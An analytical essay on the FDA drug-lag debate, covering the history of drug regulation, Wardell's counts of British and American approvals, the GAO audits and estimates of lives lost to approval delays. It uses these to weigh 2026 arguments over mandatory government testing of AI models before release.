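# The drug-lag debate and what it shows about the cost of delaying AI models for testing

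## What the drug lag was, and why it is cited in disputes over AI testing

The drug lag is how much later a medicine becomes available in one country than in another. Some authors also count medicines that never arrive. The term comes from a dispute over the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In the 1970s it became clear that British doctors could prescribe new medicines that American doctors could not yet get. *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation* (2002) attributes the difference to two styles of control, largely informal in Britain and heavily centralised in America, and cites studies that found an American lag until at least the mid-1990s. Critics of the FDA charged that Americans died because of the wait and that it weakened the American drug industry.

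In 2026 opponents of mandatory testing for AI models revived both charges, arguing that making developers wait for a government decision would keep useful tools from Americans and help China catch up. Judging the comparison requires knowing what the FDA makes drug companies do and how Congress came to give it that power.

### How American drug control grew

Until 1938 a company could sell a medicine in the United States without showing the government anything about it. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but the government had to prove a label false before it could act. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. Prosecutors, who by then also had to prove intent to defraud, showed the jury the death certificates of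 diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs against infection. The drug was dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. Meadows puts the deaths at 107, many of them children, while *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode, counts 105. No rule required the company to test the mixture for toxicity. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to file an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it.

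The 1938 law still favoured the applicant. Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago* that a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing if the FDA did not object. But the law did not specify which tests a company had to run, and an FDA history of clinical trials notes that this let officials delay a drug by asking for more data.

Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, held up US approval of thalidomide, a sedative from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal that doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Kelsey judged the company's data incomplete and kept asking for more. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024)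 puts the number of deformed babies at more than 10,000, mainly in Europe and Australia, and the number of American victims at 12. Some Americans had taken thalidomide experimentally, because companies at the time routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on their patients without having to tell the FDA.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices, advertising and weak evidence of effectiveness since the late 1950s, with little result. Congress took up his bill after *The Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October 1962, according to an FDA summary, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The law is known as the 1962 amendments, or the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

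The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* made three changes relevant to the drug lag. First, a company had to prove that its drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The proof of effectiveness had to be "substantial evidence", which the law defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. Second, a company could no longer sell a new drug across state lines just because the FDA had not objected; the agency had to approve it first. Third, the law brought human experiments under federal control by allowing the government to demand reports of animal tests before any trial on people and by requiring investigators, with some exceptions, to obtain their subjects' consent.

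Critics have complained ever since that the new requirements did not address the problem that prompted them. In *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), an early and influential statement of the case against the FDA, the pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna wrote that the requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. Hooper and Henderson add that thalidomide did what its makers promised. The problem was that it was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs.

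They are right about the effectiveness requirement, but the complaint fits the rest of the law less well. Under the 1938 rules, thalidomide could have reached the market if a less stubborn reviewer had let the 60 days run out, and the Americans who received it experimentally did so without federal oversight. More testing alone probably would not have exposed the danger. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers who argue that laboratories of the time did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed it. Americans were protected largely by the drug lag itself, during which patients abroad took the drug and the harm came to light.

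### From laboratory to sale

GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the long series of steps a new medicine went through after 1962. Researchers first screened large numbers of chemical compounds in laboratory animals and picked out the few that looked promising. Before giving one of these to people, the sponsor (usually a company) filed the animal results and its plans with the FDA. Controlled trials on patients followed. If they went well, the sponsor submitted a new drug application, which contained full reports of the animal and human studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods, the proposed label, and samples if the agency wanted them. At the FDA, a physician read the clinical results, a pharmacologist the animal results, and a chemist the manufacturing data.

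Development time is everything before a company applies for approval, and review time runs from the application to approval. Much of the drug-lag debate depends on distinguishing the two, because either can delay a medicine's arrival in a country. Most development time is needed for scientific reasons. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that most drugs entering human testing fail, and that trials take years because patients differ in age, genetics, diet and prior treatment. But the law also affects development time, since a company that must prove effectiveness has to run the trials that prove it. Hooper and Henderson consider this requirement the largest source of delay, larger than the time it takes to show that a drug is safe. Review time alone therefore understates the delay the 1962 amendments may have caused, while the total of development and review time greatly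 overstates it.

Only review time had a statutory limit. Within 180 days of filing, the FDA had either to approve the application or to offer the company a hearing on whether it could be approved. The agency had to respond but did not have to approve the drug, and the two sides could agree to take longer. Congress saw the limit as a compromise. The health department's *FDA Drug Review Timeline Transparency; Statement of Policy* quotes the Senate Judiciary Committee of 1962, which wanted drugs to pass the relevant tests but also feared that government control might become so rigid that the flow of new drugs would "become stifled".

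The FDA rarely met the 180-day deadline. The GAO found that of the 132 applications companies submitted in 1975, the FDA had approved 69 by the end of May 1979. Those approvals took about 20 months on average, and only one came within six months. The agency accounted for about 17 of the 20 months, and companies spent the other three repairing deficiencies. The average excludes the 63 applications that had not been approved by then, some of which presumably did not deserve approval. Reviews later became much faster, partly because drug companies have paid user fees since 1992 to fund FDA reviewers. But the health department found that 38 of 48 drugs approved in 2019 had taken more than 180 days, and the average for all 48 was 273.8 days. It added that many of the overruns may have been justified, since they often came from the agency's questions and the time applicants took to answer them.

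### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

The Senate committee's compromise reflects a problem that reviewers face in any field. Nobody fully knows what a new product will do, so a reviewer may approve a harmful one, or may refuse a good one or take too long to approve it. Thalidomide in Europe is the standard example of wrongful approval. For wrongful delay, critics usually cite the beta-blockers, a family of heart and blood-pressure drugs that Americans got later than Europeans did.

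If the tests and staff stay the same, a reviewer who becomes more cautious will approve fewer harmful drugs but delay or reject more good ones. Critics think the FDA has a strong incentive to lean towards caution, because the parents of a child harmed by an approved drug know what happened and whom to blame, while the family of someone who died while a drug was under review may never learn that the drug existed. The GAO, which had no stake in the critics' case, found some support for this. It listed intense scrutiny from Congress and consumer groups and the FDA's conservative approach among the causes of long reviews, and noted that expert committees in other countries shielded regulators from such pressure.

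But some of the delay did not come from a trade-off between speed and safety. The GAO also blamed vague guidelines, slow feedback to companies, uneven workloads and incomplete applications. Delays from these causes protect nobody, and an agency can eliminate them without approving any additional dangerous drugs.

Hooper and Henderson argue that a lack of good new drugs often hurts orders of magnitude more people than dangerous drugs do. They cite an estimate by the economist Frank Lichtenberg that modern drugs account for three quarters of the recent gain in life expectancy. That estimate covers the total benefit of medicines, so it doesn't show how much health patients lose when a typical new drug arrives a year late, or how many harmful drugs a faster review would let through.

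### The drug lag as an argument about AI

Pre-deployment review is testing of an AI model by a government or other outside body before its public release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this by agreement with developers. Its evaluators look for capabilities that bear on national security, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that the tests show what the model can do. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This review is voluntary, as is the framework in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order that invites developers to give the government up to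 30 days' access and disclaims any mandatory licence. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in disguise.

People who want mandatory review, in which a model cannot be released until it has been reviewed, have often pointed to medicine as the example to follow. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they had been proven safe, as the FDA requires for drugs. In October Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Opponents respond by citing the FDA's record.

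The most direct reply is Out of Control's 2026 essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which begins with the beta-blockers and describes an "invisible graveyard" of patients who died while effective treatments waited. It argues that delaying a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, could do more damage than delaying a treatment, because a single model serves hospitals, laboratories and cyber defenders at once. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models are released and replaced. That comparison confuses development time with review time. Reviews of the drugs approved in 2019 lasted nine months on average, which is between 5 and 8 percent of a 10-to-15-year span. Nine months would still be a very long wait for an AI model, but it is the relevant figure for a proposal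 to add a review to a finished product.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has put more weight on foreign competition. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in June, in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." At a G20 meeting in September, he warned that new models would get stuck in a long queue when companies were releasing them every two months (IANS, 2026). The companies also have a commercial interest, because federal requirements could hurt their profits by slowing releases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). The original argument about drugs is also still being made, now with China rather than Europe as the comparison. The Washington Examiner's *China is racing to cure cancer. America can't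 afford to lose* argues that slow FDA approvals are causing America to lose its leadership in medicine.

The argument is that review causes delay, which harms people at home because they go without the product in the meantime. The delay is also said to shift the industry's advantage to firms abroad that do not have to wait. These two effects are independent, so a slow review could lead to deaths without harming the industry, or the reverse.

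The claim that review delays products and the claim that this delay harms people in the reviewing country need separate evidence. Showing that review causes delay requires subtracting the delay that would have happened anyway, because companies test their own products and choose which country to launch in first. The harm depends on whether the product is good, how much better it is than what people already have, and how quickly they would have adopted it.

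The step from delay to lost advantage is the least obvious of the three. The 1962 amendments applied to every new drug on the American market, so a Swiss company waited for the FDA just as an American one did. The American company could sell in Britain in the meantime. The wait would favour foreign firms only if something else were also true, for instance that American companies depended more on sales at home to pay for their research. In Sacks's version, a month of review takes a month off the American lead only if the developer stops work on the next model while the government tests the current one.

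## How the gap between American and European approvals was measured

By the late 1960s doctors and drug companies could name many medicines that had reached Europe before America. Their lists proved little because they left out drugs that Americans had got first, and most also left out drugs sold in only one of the countries compared. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, tried to include all of these drugs in his count. His 1973 paper, *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, covered 1962 to 1971, and researchers were still updating the count in 1989.

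### Wardell's count

Wardell listed the new drugs in nine therapeutic areas, including heart disease, infection and lung disease, and looked up the year each drug went on sale in Britain and in the United States. No single source had all the dates, and one of the main ones, a market-research service, covered retail pharmacies but not hospitals. He then sorted the drugs by where doctors could prescribe them at the end of 1971, and recorded how many years one country had led the other for drugs available in both, or how long the drug had been on sale if only one country had it.

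The updated version of the study, in Wardell and Lasagna's book, covered 180 drugs. By the end of 1971, 82 of them were on sale in both Britain and the United States. Britain got 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 appeared in both countries in the same year. The remaining 98 drugs were on sale in only one country, 77 in Britain and 21 in the United States.

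The figure of 2.8 years is the average lead for drugs that Britain got first, so it ignores every drug that America got first. Wardell and Lasagna added up the leads on both sides, which came to 120 "drug-years" for Britain and 59 for the United States. The difference, spread over all 82 shared drugs, is about nine months per drug. Three quarters of Britain's total net lead came from drugs available in only one of the two countries, which gave Britain 256 drug-years and the United States 68 when counted the same way.

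*The drug lag revisited* (Wardell, 1978), the first update, covered 1972 to 1976, when 82 new drugs appeared in Britain or the United States. Only 29 percent of them had reached both countries by the end of 1976. Of those, 2.4 times as many had appeared first in Britain as in the United States. Of the drugs available in only one country, Britain had 2.6 times as many as the United States.

A further update, *The drug lag* (1989), covered 1977 to 1987. Britain got 114 drugs first, by an average of 60.7 months, and the United States got 41 first, by an average of 28.9 months. Seventy drugs were available only in Britain, and 54 only in the United States. The British lead was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and shortest for drugs against infection, at 0.8 years. The study's overall lag was 1.9 years for both 1978 to 1982 and 1983 to 1987. That is far less than 60.7 months, presumably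 because the American leads offset the British ones.

These counts give conflicting evidence on whether the gap was closing. From the first count to the last, the ratio of British-only to American-only drugs fell from nearly 4 to 1.3, but Britain's average lead on the drugs it got first grew from 2.8 years to about five. Part of that growth may come from the method, which leaves a drug's wait out of the average until the FDA approves the drug and then includes the whole wait. If the FDA clears a backlog of old foreign drugs, the average lead can therefore grow.

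### How the average depends on the drugs counted

Wardell and Lasagna's tables list few enough respiratory drugs to work through by hand. Four of these drugs had reached both countries by 1973.

| Drug | Britain | United States | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcysteine (loosens mucus) | 1965 | 1963 | United States, by 2 years |
| Isoetharine (opens the airways) | 1970 | 1961, only in a combination product | United States, by 9 years |
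| Metaproterenol (opens the airways) | 1962 | 1973 | Britain, by 11 years |
| Cromolyn sodium (prevents asthma attacks) | 1968 | 1973 | Britain, by 5 years |

Only acetylcysteine met the rules for inclusion in the 1962–71 average. Metaproterenol and cromolyn reached the United States after the cut-off, and isoetharine was not sold there as a single drug. The United States was two years ahead on acetylcysteine.

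Moving the cut-off to 1973 adds metaproterenol and cromolyn, and the average British lead becomes (11 + 5 − 2) / 3, or 4.7 years. Including isoetharine as well reduces it to (11 + 5 − 2 − 9) / 4, or 1.25 years. None of these figures includes the five other respiratory drugs that were available in Britain but not in America. One of them was albuterol, which British asthma specialists by then preferred to every other drug of its kind.

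The full study's results are much steadier than this because it has 82 shared drugs instead of three or four, but they still depend on the length of the period. A drug that goes on sale in London in December 1976 counts as exclusively British in a study that ends that month, even if the FDA approves it in January. That is probably one reason 71 percent of the drugs in the five-year update were on sale in only one country, compared with 54 percent in the original ten-year study.

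### What the auditors found in the FDA's files

Wardell's dates show when a drug became available but not what delayed it. The GAO could look at the FDA's files on the 132 applications from 1975.

The GAO auditors' 20-month average depends on which applications they counted. *The Food and Drug Administration's Drug Approval Process* (Ahart, 1979), a GAO director's testimony given while the study was under way, compared it with the FDA's own figure of 34 months for drugs approved in fiscal 1978. The GAO left out applications that were still waiting, while the FDA counted drugs approved in a single year, including some whose applications had been waiting for several years. *Rx* (Wardell, 1979), a magazine article published later that year, quoted only the 34-month figure.

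The FDA had asked for more information on 129 of the 132 applications, in some cases four times. In a group of 25 that the GAO examined, the chemistry and manufacturing review took 17 months on average, about nine months longer than the medical and animal reviews. The FDA spent part of that time inspecting factories and checking companies' laboratory methods. Reviewers also changed partway through 17 of 45 applications, and companies complained that new reviewers went through all the data again.

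The auditors also followed up 20 applications that the FDA had still not approved. The manufacturers generally accepted the agency's objections, but Ahart told Congress that some had given low priority to fixing the problems because they expected a limited market.

The GAO compared approval times for 14 drugs that the FDA had classed as important and approved between July 1975 and February 1978, and that European countries had also approved. The FDA took an average of 23 months, compared with 28 in Sweden, 17 in Norway, 16 in Canada, 12 in Switzerland and 5 in Britain. The foreign figures came from interviews because the GAO had no legal right to see other governments' records.

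The GAO also reported that 13 of the 14 drugs were available in at least one of the five foreign countries before they reached Americans. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the United States with whichever of the five countries was quickest for each drug. If all six countries were equally quick, each would come first for about one drug in six, so the United States would still be behind at least one other country on 11 or 12 of the 14 drugs.

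### Filing, development and review

For any one drug, the lag between two countries has two parts:

lag = difference in application dates + difference in review times

The lag for prazosin, a drug for high blood pressure, came entirely from the FDA's longer review. According to the GAO, the drug's maker applied to the FDA in February 1973 and to the British regulator in April. The British approved it that October and the FDA in June 1976. The FDA's review took 34 months longer, but the lag was 32 months because the company had applied there two months earlier. Review also caused the lag for cimetidine, an ulcer drug. The FDA received the application two months before the British did and approved the drug nine months after them.

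Sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, shows the reverse. Both the GAO and Wardell cited it as an American delay of about six years, since Swiss patients could get it in May 1972 and Americans only in February 1978. But the GAO's appendix lists a review time of five months for the FDA and 45 for the Swiss. By those figures, the American application came about nine years after the Swiss one. Similarly, somatotropin, a growth hormone for children, reached Sweden 62 months before the United States, but the FDA had the application for only the last 15 of those months.

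A company may apply late for reasons unrelated to the regulator. In its reply to the GAO, the health department argued that companies tend to launch a drug first in the country where they developed it, so every country will get foreign drugs late. That could explain the delay for drugs from European firms, but not for some American ones. Wardell noted that the United States was the fifteenth country to get indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory, and the thirty-ninth to get cephalexin, an antibiotic, although American firms had developed both. These rankings don't measure how many months patients waited, and they are rough. Wardell ranked the United States fifty-sixth for cromolyn in the 1975 book and sixty-fifth in 1979. Still, if companies preferred to launch at home, the United States should have been among the first countries to get American drugs.

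Regulation can also delay an application by lengthening drug development. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* (Nightingale, 1981), an account by an FDA official, describes a 30-day wait before human trials could begin, followed by three phases of trials that started with a small number of healthy people and ended with sometimes 3,000 or more patients. Wardell estimated that drugs approved in 1976 had spent about six years in clinical testing and two and a half in review.

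Some of that testing may have duplicated work abroad. The GAO thought that important drugs might arrive sooner if the FDA accepted well-controlled foreign trials, and it asked the agency to clarify its policy. Wardell gave the example of chenodeoxycholic acid, which dissolves gallstones. He wrote that foreign studies had already shown that it worked, yet the company still had to complete American ones. When a company repeats a trial to satisfy the FDA, the delay looks like late filing, even though the regulator caused it.

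The lag therefore has at least three sources: the company's choice of when to enter a market, the testing that regulators require, and the review. Wardell's counts combine all three. The GAO measured review time separately, but neither it nor Wardell measured how much of that testing the companies would have done without the 1962 amendments. The prazosin and cimetidine cases are strong evidence that FDA review delayed some drugs by many months. For valproate and somatotropin, the dates alone don't show whether the FDA or the company caused the delay.

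### Whether the missing drugs mattered

Wardell's count gives every drug the same weight, so guanoxan and albuterol, which were available in Britain but not in America, each add one to the British total. Guanoxan was effective against high blood pressure but often harmed the liver, and doctors kept it for patients whom other drugs had failed. Wardell and Lasagna calculated from pharmacy supplies that in 1971 it provided less than 0.25% as many days of treatment as methyldopa, a standard drug. They had also surveyed asthma specialists at British teaching hospitals about albuterol. The specialists estimated that if they lost both albuterol and metaproterenol, only a third of the patients taking either drug would be unaffected, and nearly half would have worse control of their asthma.

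A simple count of missing drugs can even make a regulator's success look like a failure. Ibufenac, an arthritis drug, went on sale in Britain but not in the United States, and its maker later withdrew it because it damaged the liver. Before the withdrawal, such a count would have included ibufenac among the drugs that Americans lacked.

Wardell answered the charge that many missing drugs were unimportant by arguing that patients respond differently to the same drug. Two drugs that each help half of patients might together help everyone, if they help different halves. This is a good reason to want a second drug, and sometimes a third. But how much each new drug adds depends on how many patients the existing drugs don't help, which a count of missing drugs doesn't measure.

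According to the GAO, the FDA judged that the drugs in 109 of the 132 applications from 1975 offered little or no therapeutic gain. Many were new versions of drugs already on the market, which Wardell's method would not have counted as new drugs. The 11 important drugs that the FDA approved from that year's applications took longer on average than the others, at 21 months compared with 19.

The count understates the lag in one respect, because Wardell recorded only when a drug first went on sale, not when the FDA approved it for each use. Propranolol reached the United States about three years after Britain, but the FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1976. American doctors could prescribe it for that anyway, though Wardell and Lasagna warned that this could count against a doctor in a malpractice suit.

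### Britain and the rest of Europe

Wardell chose Britain because its standards of medical practice resembled America's and because it was the only other English-speaking country that developed drugs in large numbers. These are sensible reasons, but Britain also had the fastest regulator of the six in the GAO's comparison and left much of the judgement about whether a drug worked to doctors. Comparing America with Britain is a fair way to ask what patients might gain from lighter regulation, but it can't reliably show whether America was unusually slow.

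The American record looks much better when compared with Scandinavia's. According to the GAO's dates, the United States had 11 of the 14 important drugs before Norway did, and at least seven before Sweden. Norwegian reviews were shorter than American ones, but when the auditors visited, companies had not applied to sell seven of the drugs there. This comparison is biased in favor of the United States because the sample contained only drugs that the FDA had already approved. That excluded drugs such as alprenolol, a heart drug available in Sweden but not in the United States. Andersson's 1992 review of the drug-lag literature also found that Sweden and Norway were slow.

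Wardell and Lasagna also compared America with France, using 27 drugs that went on sale in America between 1965 and 1969. On average, these drugs reached France a year earlier. The median lag was zero, however, because France was first with 12, America was first with nine, and six appeared in both countries in the same year. Two drugs, which reached France seven and nine years earlier, account for more than half of the net difference. Without them, the average lag falls to about six months. The comparison also leaves out drugs that never reached America, which were most of the problem in the British figures.

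Wardell's count is also limited because it begins in 1962, the year of the amendments, so it cannot show whether Britain was already ahead. He and Lasagna recognised that a researcher could compare one country before and after a change in the law, or several countries at the same time, and that each design has its own confounding factors. The updates do follow the gap over time. Wardell found that the largest differences had narrowed by 1976. He credited more realistic regulation and better clinical studies in America, greater caution in Britain, and foreign firms that had become better at entering the American market, but said it was difficult to tell how much each had contributed.

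Donald Kennedy, the biologist who ran the FDA from 1977 to 1979, answered Wardell's group in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1978. In a 1996 interview for the FDA's history office, he recalled that he had argued the agency was only a little slower than its foreign counterparts. He said every country has a drug lag, because some drug will always be approved somewhere else first and its admirers will complain. He also asked "who's to say what the point of optimum social utility is". He thought the Rochester group's studies were very shallow, and pointed out that drug companies had paid for much of its work.

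Wardell complained that FDA commissioners denied the lag while in office. Kennedy said he had not. When Time's *Medicine* reported on the 1975 book, Kennedy's predecessor, Alexander Schmidt, conceded that a lag existed. Both men disagreed with Wardell about its size and whether it did any harm.

Kennedy's point that every country has a lag is a good objection to a list of drugs that Europeans got first, but Britain was still well ahead in a count that included drugs that Americans got first. The industry funding is a reason to check Wardell's choices of country, period and drugs, but the GAO had no such funding and also found that British reviews were much faster. "A little slower" fairly describes the nine-month average lag for drugs that both countries had by 1971, but not the 77 drugs that only Britain had or the 1.9-year lag that remained in the 1980s.

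## How delay was turned into estimates of lives lost

A lag in months does not show how many people died because of it. To estimate deaths, critics of the FDA multiplied four numbers:

lives lost = patients eligible per year × share who would have received the drug × reduction in their risk of death × years of delay

In *Deadly Overcaution* (1990), the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, estimated how many people died because of the delay in approving streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. American hospitals treated about 700,000 heart-attack patients a year, and 9 percent of them died there. Streptokinase cut such deaths by 18 percent, so giving it to all of these patients would save about 11,000 lives a year. The FDA took two years to approve the drug as an intravenous treatment, so CEI estimated that the delay led to 22,000 deaths.

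That figure is based on the assumption that every patient would have received streptokinase from the first day. If only a third would have received it, the two-year delay caused a little over 7,000 deaths.

CEI answered this objection when it made a similar estimate for misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and related painkillers can cause. It conceded that few patients took misoprostol in its first months on sale. But it argued that without the FDA's nine-and-a-half-month review, the drug would have reached the level of use it had a year after approval that much sooner. This answer holds if a delay moves the whole course of adoption to a later date, because the eventual loss then depends on the level at which use settles, not on how quickly it gets there.

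Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year if every eligible patient took it, and use rises by four percentage points a year until it levels off at 40 percent. A three-year delay eventually causes 12,000 deaths, compared with 30,000 if every eligible patient would have taken the drug as soon as it went on sale. If a better drug replaces it five years after it could first have gone on sale, the delay causes only 4,200 deaths, because few patients would have been taking it by then. If use depends mainly on something other than approval, such as a public health campaign, the delay may cause very few deaths.

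The reduction in risk is often uncertain too. CEI reached its estimate of 8,000 to 15,000 lives for misoprostol by assuming that the drug, which prevented 94 percent of ulcers, would also prevent 94 percent of the deaths they caused. In 1987, an FDA committee voted against TPA, a newer clot-dissolving drug, because it wanted evidence that patients lived longer. Researchers had already stopped a trial comparing TPA with streptokinase because TPA seemed so much more effective. CEI criticised the committee's decision, but noted that a later study cast doubt on whether TPA was better.

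### Nitrazepam

Nitrazepam, a sleeping drug, went on sale in Britain in 1965. Its main advantage over older drugs such as the barbiturates was that overdoses were rarely fatal. Wardell and Lasagna cite a poisoning centre that treated 102 people who had overdosed on it, none of whom became deeply unconscious. The United States did not approve a sleeping drug from the same family, the benzodiazepines, until flurazepam in 1971.

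To estimate how many deaths this delay caused, Wardell and Lasagna started with 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping drugs, recorded by a national clearinghouse for 1966 and 1969. At that rate, there would be more than 3,700 deaths in five years. That figure includes people who would have kept taking the older drugs, so they estimated the preventable share from New Zealand, where nitrazepam made up a third of sleeping-drug use by 1971. A third of 3,700 is about 1,200 preventable deaths.

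Even the figure of 1,200 is right only if Americans would have used nitrazepam as much as New Zealanders did, and from the start. New Zealand's poisons centre had written to every doctor there to recommend nitrazepam or a similar drug. If American use had climbed steadily from zero to a third over the five years, the drug would have prevented about 600 deaths in that period, although the late start would have caused more deaths afterwards. American doctors could also prescribe other benzodiazepines, such as Valium, for sleep, though the FDA had not approved them for it. Doctors who still chose barbiturates might have been slow to take up nitrazepam. But Wardell and Lasagna thought that the clearinghouse missed many deaths, which would make all of these figures too low.

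The larger problem is working out how long the FDA delayed nitrazepam, because its maker, Roche, had not applied to sell it as a sleeping drug in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna suspected that the cost of an application and the FDA's reluctance to accept foreign trials had discouraged Roche from applying, but they could not establish how much either had mattered.

Others dropped these qualifications when they repeated the figure. Henninger, an editor at *The Wall Street Journal*, writes in the encyclopedia article *Drug Lag* that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because the FDA did not clear nitrazepam until 1971. That figure is the total number of deaths rather than the preventable third, and the drug that arrived in 1971 was flurazepam, not nitrazepam. In 1979, Wardell was still listing nitrazepam among the drugs missing from America.

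### Beta-blockers and the figure of 10,000 lives a year

Beta-blockers reduce the effects of adrenaline on the heart. Doctors used them for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and high blood pressure before trials showed that they could also prevent deaths among heart attack survivors. The best-known claim about the drug lag is that the FDA's delay in allowing this last use led to about 10,000 American deaths a year.

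The figure goes back at least to 1978, when Wardell replied to Donald Kennedy's defence of the FDA. CEI quotes Wardell as writing that proper use of practolol, a British beta-blocker, "could now be saving 10,000 lives each year". His 1979 magazine article, *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, gave the figure as "at least 10,000" if doctors used practolol "optimally". The article does not give the number of patients or the reduction in risk behind this estimate.

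Better support for Wardell's figure came in November 1981, when the FDA approved timolol, another beta-blocker, for preventing second heart attacks. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, quotes the agency's own estimate that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. That estimate made Wardell's figure plausible as an upper limit on how many lives the drugs could save. To calculate the total lives lost, critics also had to decide when the delay began, and they chose very different dates.

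| Period counted as delay | Length | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| From propranolol's sale in Britain to its sale in America, 1965–68 | 3 years | About 30,000 |
| From Sweden's approval of alprenolol for use after heart attacks to Wardell's article, about 1976–79 | 3 years | 30,000 |
| From the first clinical evidence to the approval of timolol, 1974–81 | 7 years | 45,000–70,000 |
| From publication of the timolol trial to its approval, 1981 | 7 months | 4,000–5,800 |

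*The Invisible Graveyard*, a recent essay by Pandolfi, uses the three-year gap between British and American approval of propranolol. But Gieringer, following Wardell, dates the first clinical evidence that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks to 1974. British doctors in 1965 had no trials showing that propranolol would save heart attack survivors, so the three-year gap cannot have caused 30,000 American deaths in this way. Henninger and CEI both put the delay at 1967 to 1976, which begins seven years before that evidence and ends five years before the FDA approved the drug for this use.

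Gieringer's two totals, in the last two rows, differ twelvefold only because they count the delay from different dates. Seven months is the better measure of how long the FDA took to act on the study that persuaded it, but it leaves out any earlier time when the evidence was already good enough. Sweden's regulator, which Wardell called stringent, approved alprenolol for this use about five years before the FDA approved timolol. A five-year delay comes to 32,500 to 50,000 deaths at the FDA's estimate of lives saved. If only 40 percent of eligible patients would have taken the drug, the range falls to 13,000 to 20,000.

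Some patients could also have taken a substitute, propranolol, which had been on the American market since 1968. Doctors could have prescribed it after a heart attack, but probably few did, since the FDA did not approve it even for angina until 1973. The availability of propranolol therefore lowers the estimate by an unknown amount, but probably not to zero. The delay in approving beta-blockers for heart-attack survivors may well have caused thousands of deaths, and it remains the critics' strongest case.

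Retellings have tended to raise the number. Creators' *FDA Policies Kill*, a 2018 newspaper column, says the FDA claimed that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year, and concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting for it. It also calls the 1981 drug the first beta-blocker the FDA approved, although the FDA had approved propranolol 13 years earlier.

Later evidence suggests that full use of the drugs was slow to arrive and that their benefit has shrunk. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) describes a study by University of California San Francisco researchers, who projected that prescribing the drugs to more survivors would save just over 4,000 lives in 20 years, or about 200 a year. If full use still saved 10,000 lives a year, a gain of only 200 would mean that 98 percent of eligible patients were already taking the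 drugs, and there would have been little reason for the study. The benefit of full use had presumably fallen well below 10,000 lives a year by then.

The number of lives saved also depends on which patients get the drug. *Optimizing Beta-Blocker Use After Myocardial Infarction*, a review from 2000, reports that older patients and those with diabetes or heart failure often gain at least as much as others, because they start with a higher risk of death. If doctors tend not to give these patients the drug, a calculation based on the average benefit will overstate the lives saved.

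More recently, researchers compared nearly 22,000 matched people who did or did not take beta-blockers and found little or no difference in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, according to Science News' *Common heart treatment fails to help*. Other treatment has improved since the trials of the 1970s and 1980s, so this finding does not refute them, but it is a reason not to apply a 1981 figure to much earlier or later years.

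A treatment's effect can even be harmful. *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* (Hawkes, 2013) reports an analysis of a guideline that recommended beta-blockers during operations other than heart surgery. The guideline relied heavily on a trial by a researcher whose work other scientists later discredited. The analysts estimated that following it may have killed up to 10,000 people in Britain, so in this case adopting the treatment quickly would have caused deaths.

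### Practolol

Practolol, the drug in Wardell's estimate, had serious side effects. British doctors were prescribing it by 1969, but its harms emerged only after patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years. Gieringer counts about 1,000 claims of injury, 100 of them severe. The manufacturer never applied to sell it in the United States. In 1973 the FDA listed it among 26 drugs that were sold abroad even though the agency or the maker had stopped American testing early for safety reasons.

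Wardell knew about these harms when he made his estimate. He argued that they were small and controllable compared with the lives the drug could save, and for heart-attack survivors he was probably right. A hundred severe injuries in 250,000 patient-years is one for every 2,500 people who take the drug for a year, and the deaths prevented in such a high-risk group could easily outweigh that harm. But British specialists also used beta-blockers for angina and high blood pressure, and the same risk was much harder to justify for those patients because they had other drugs.

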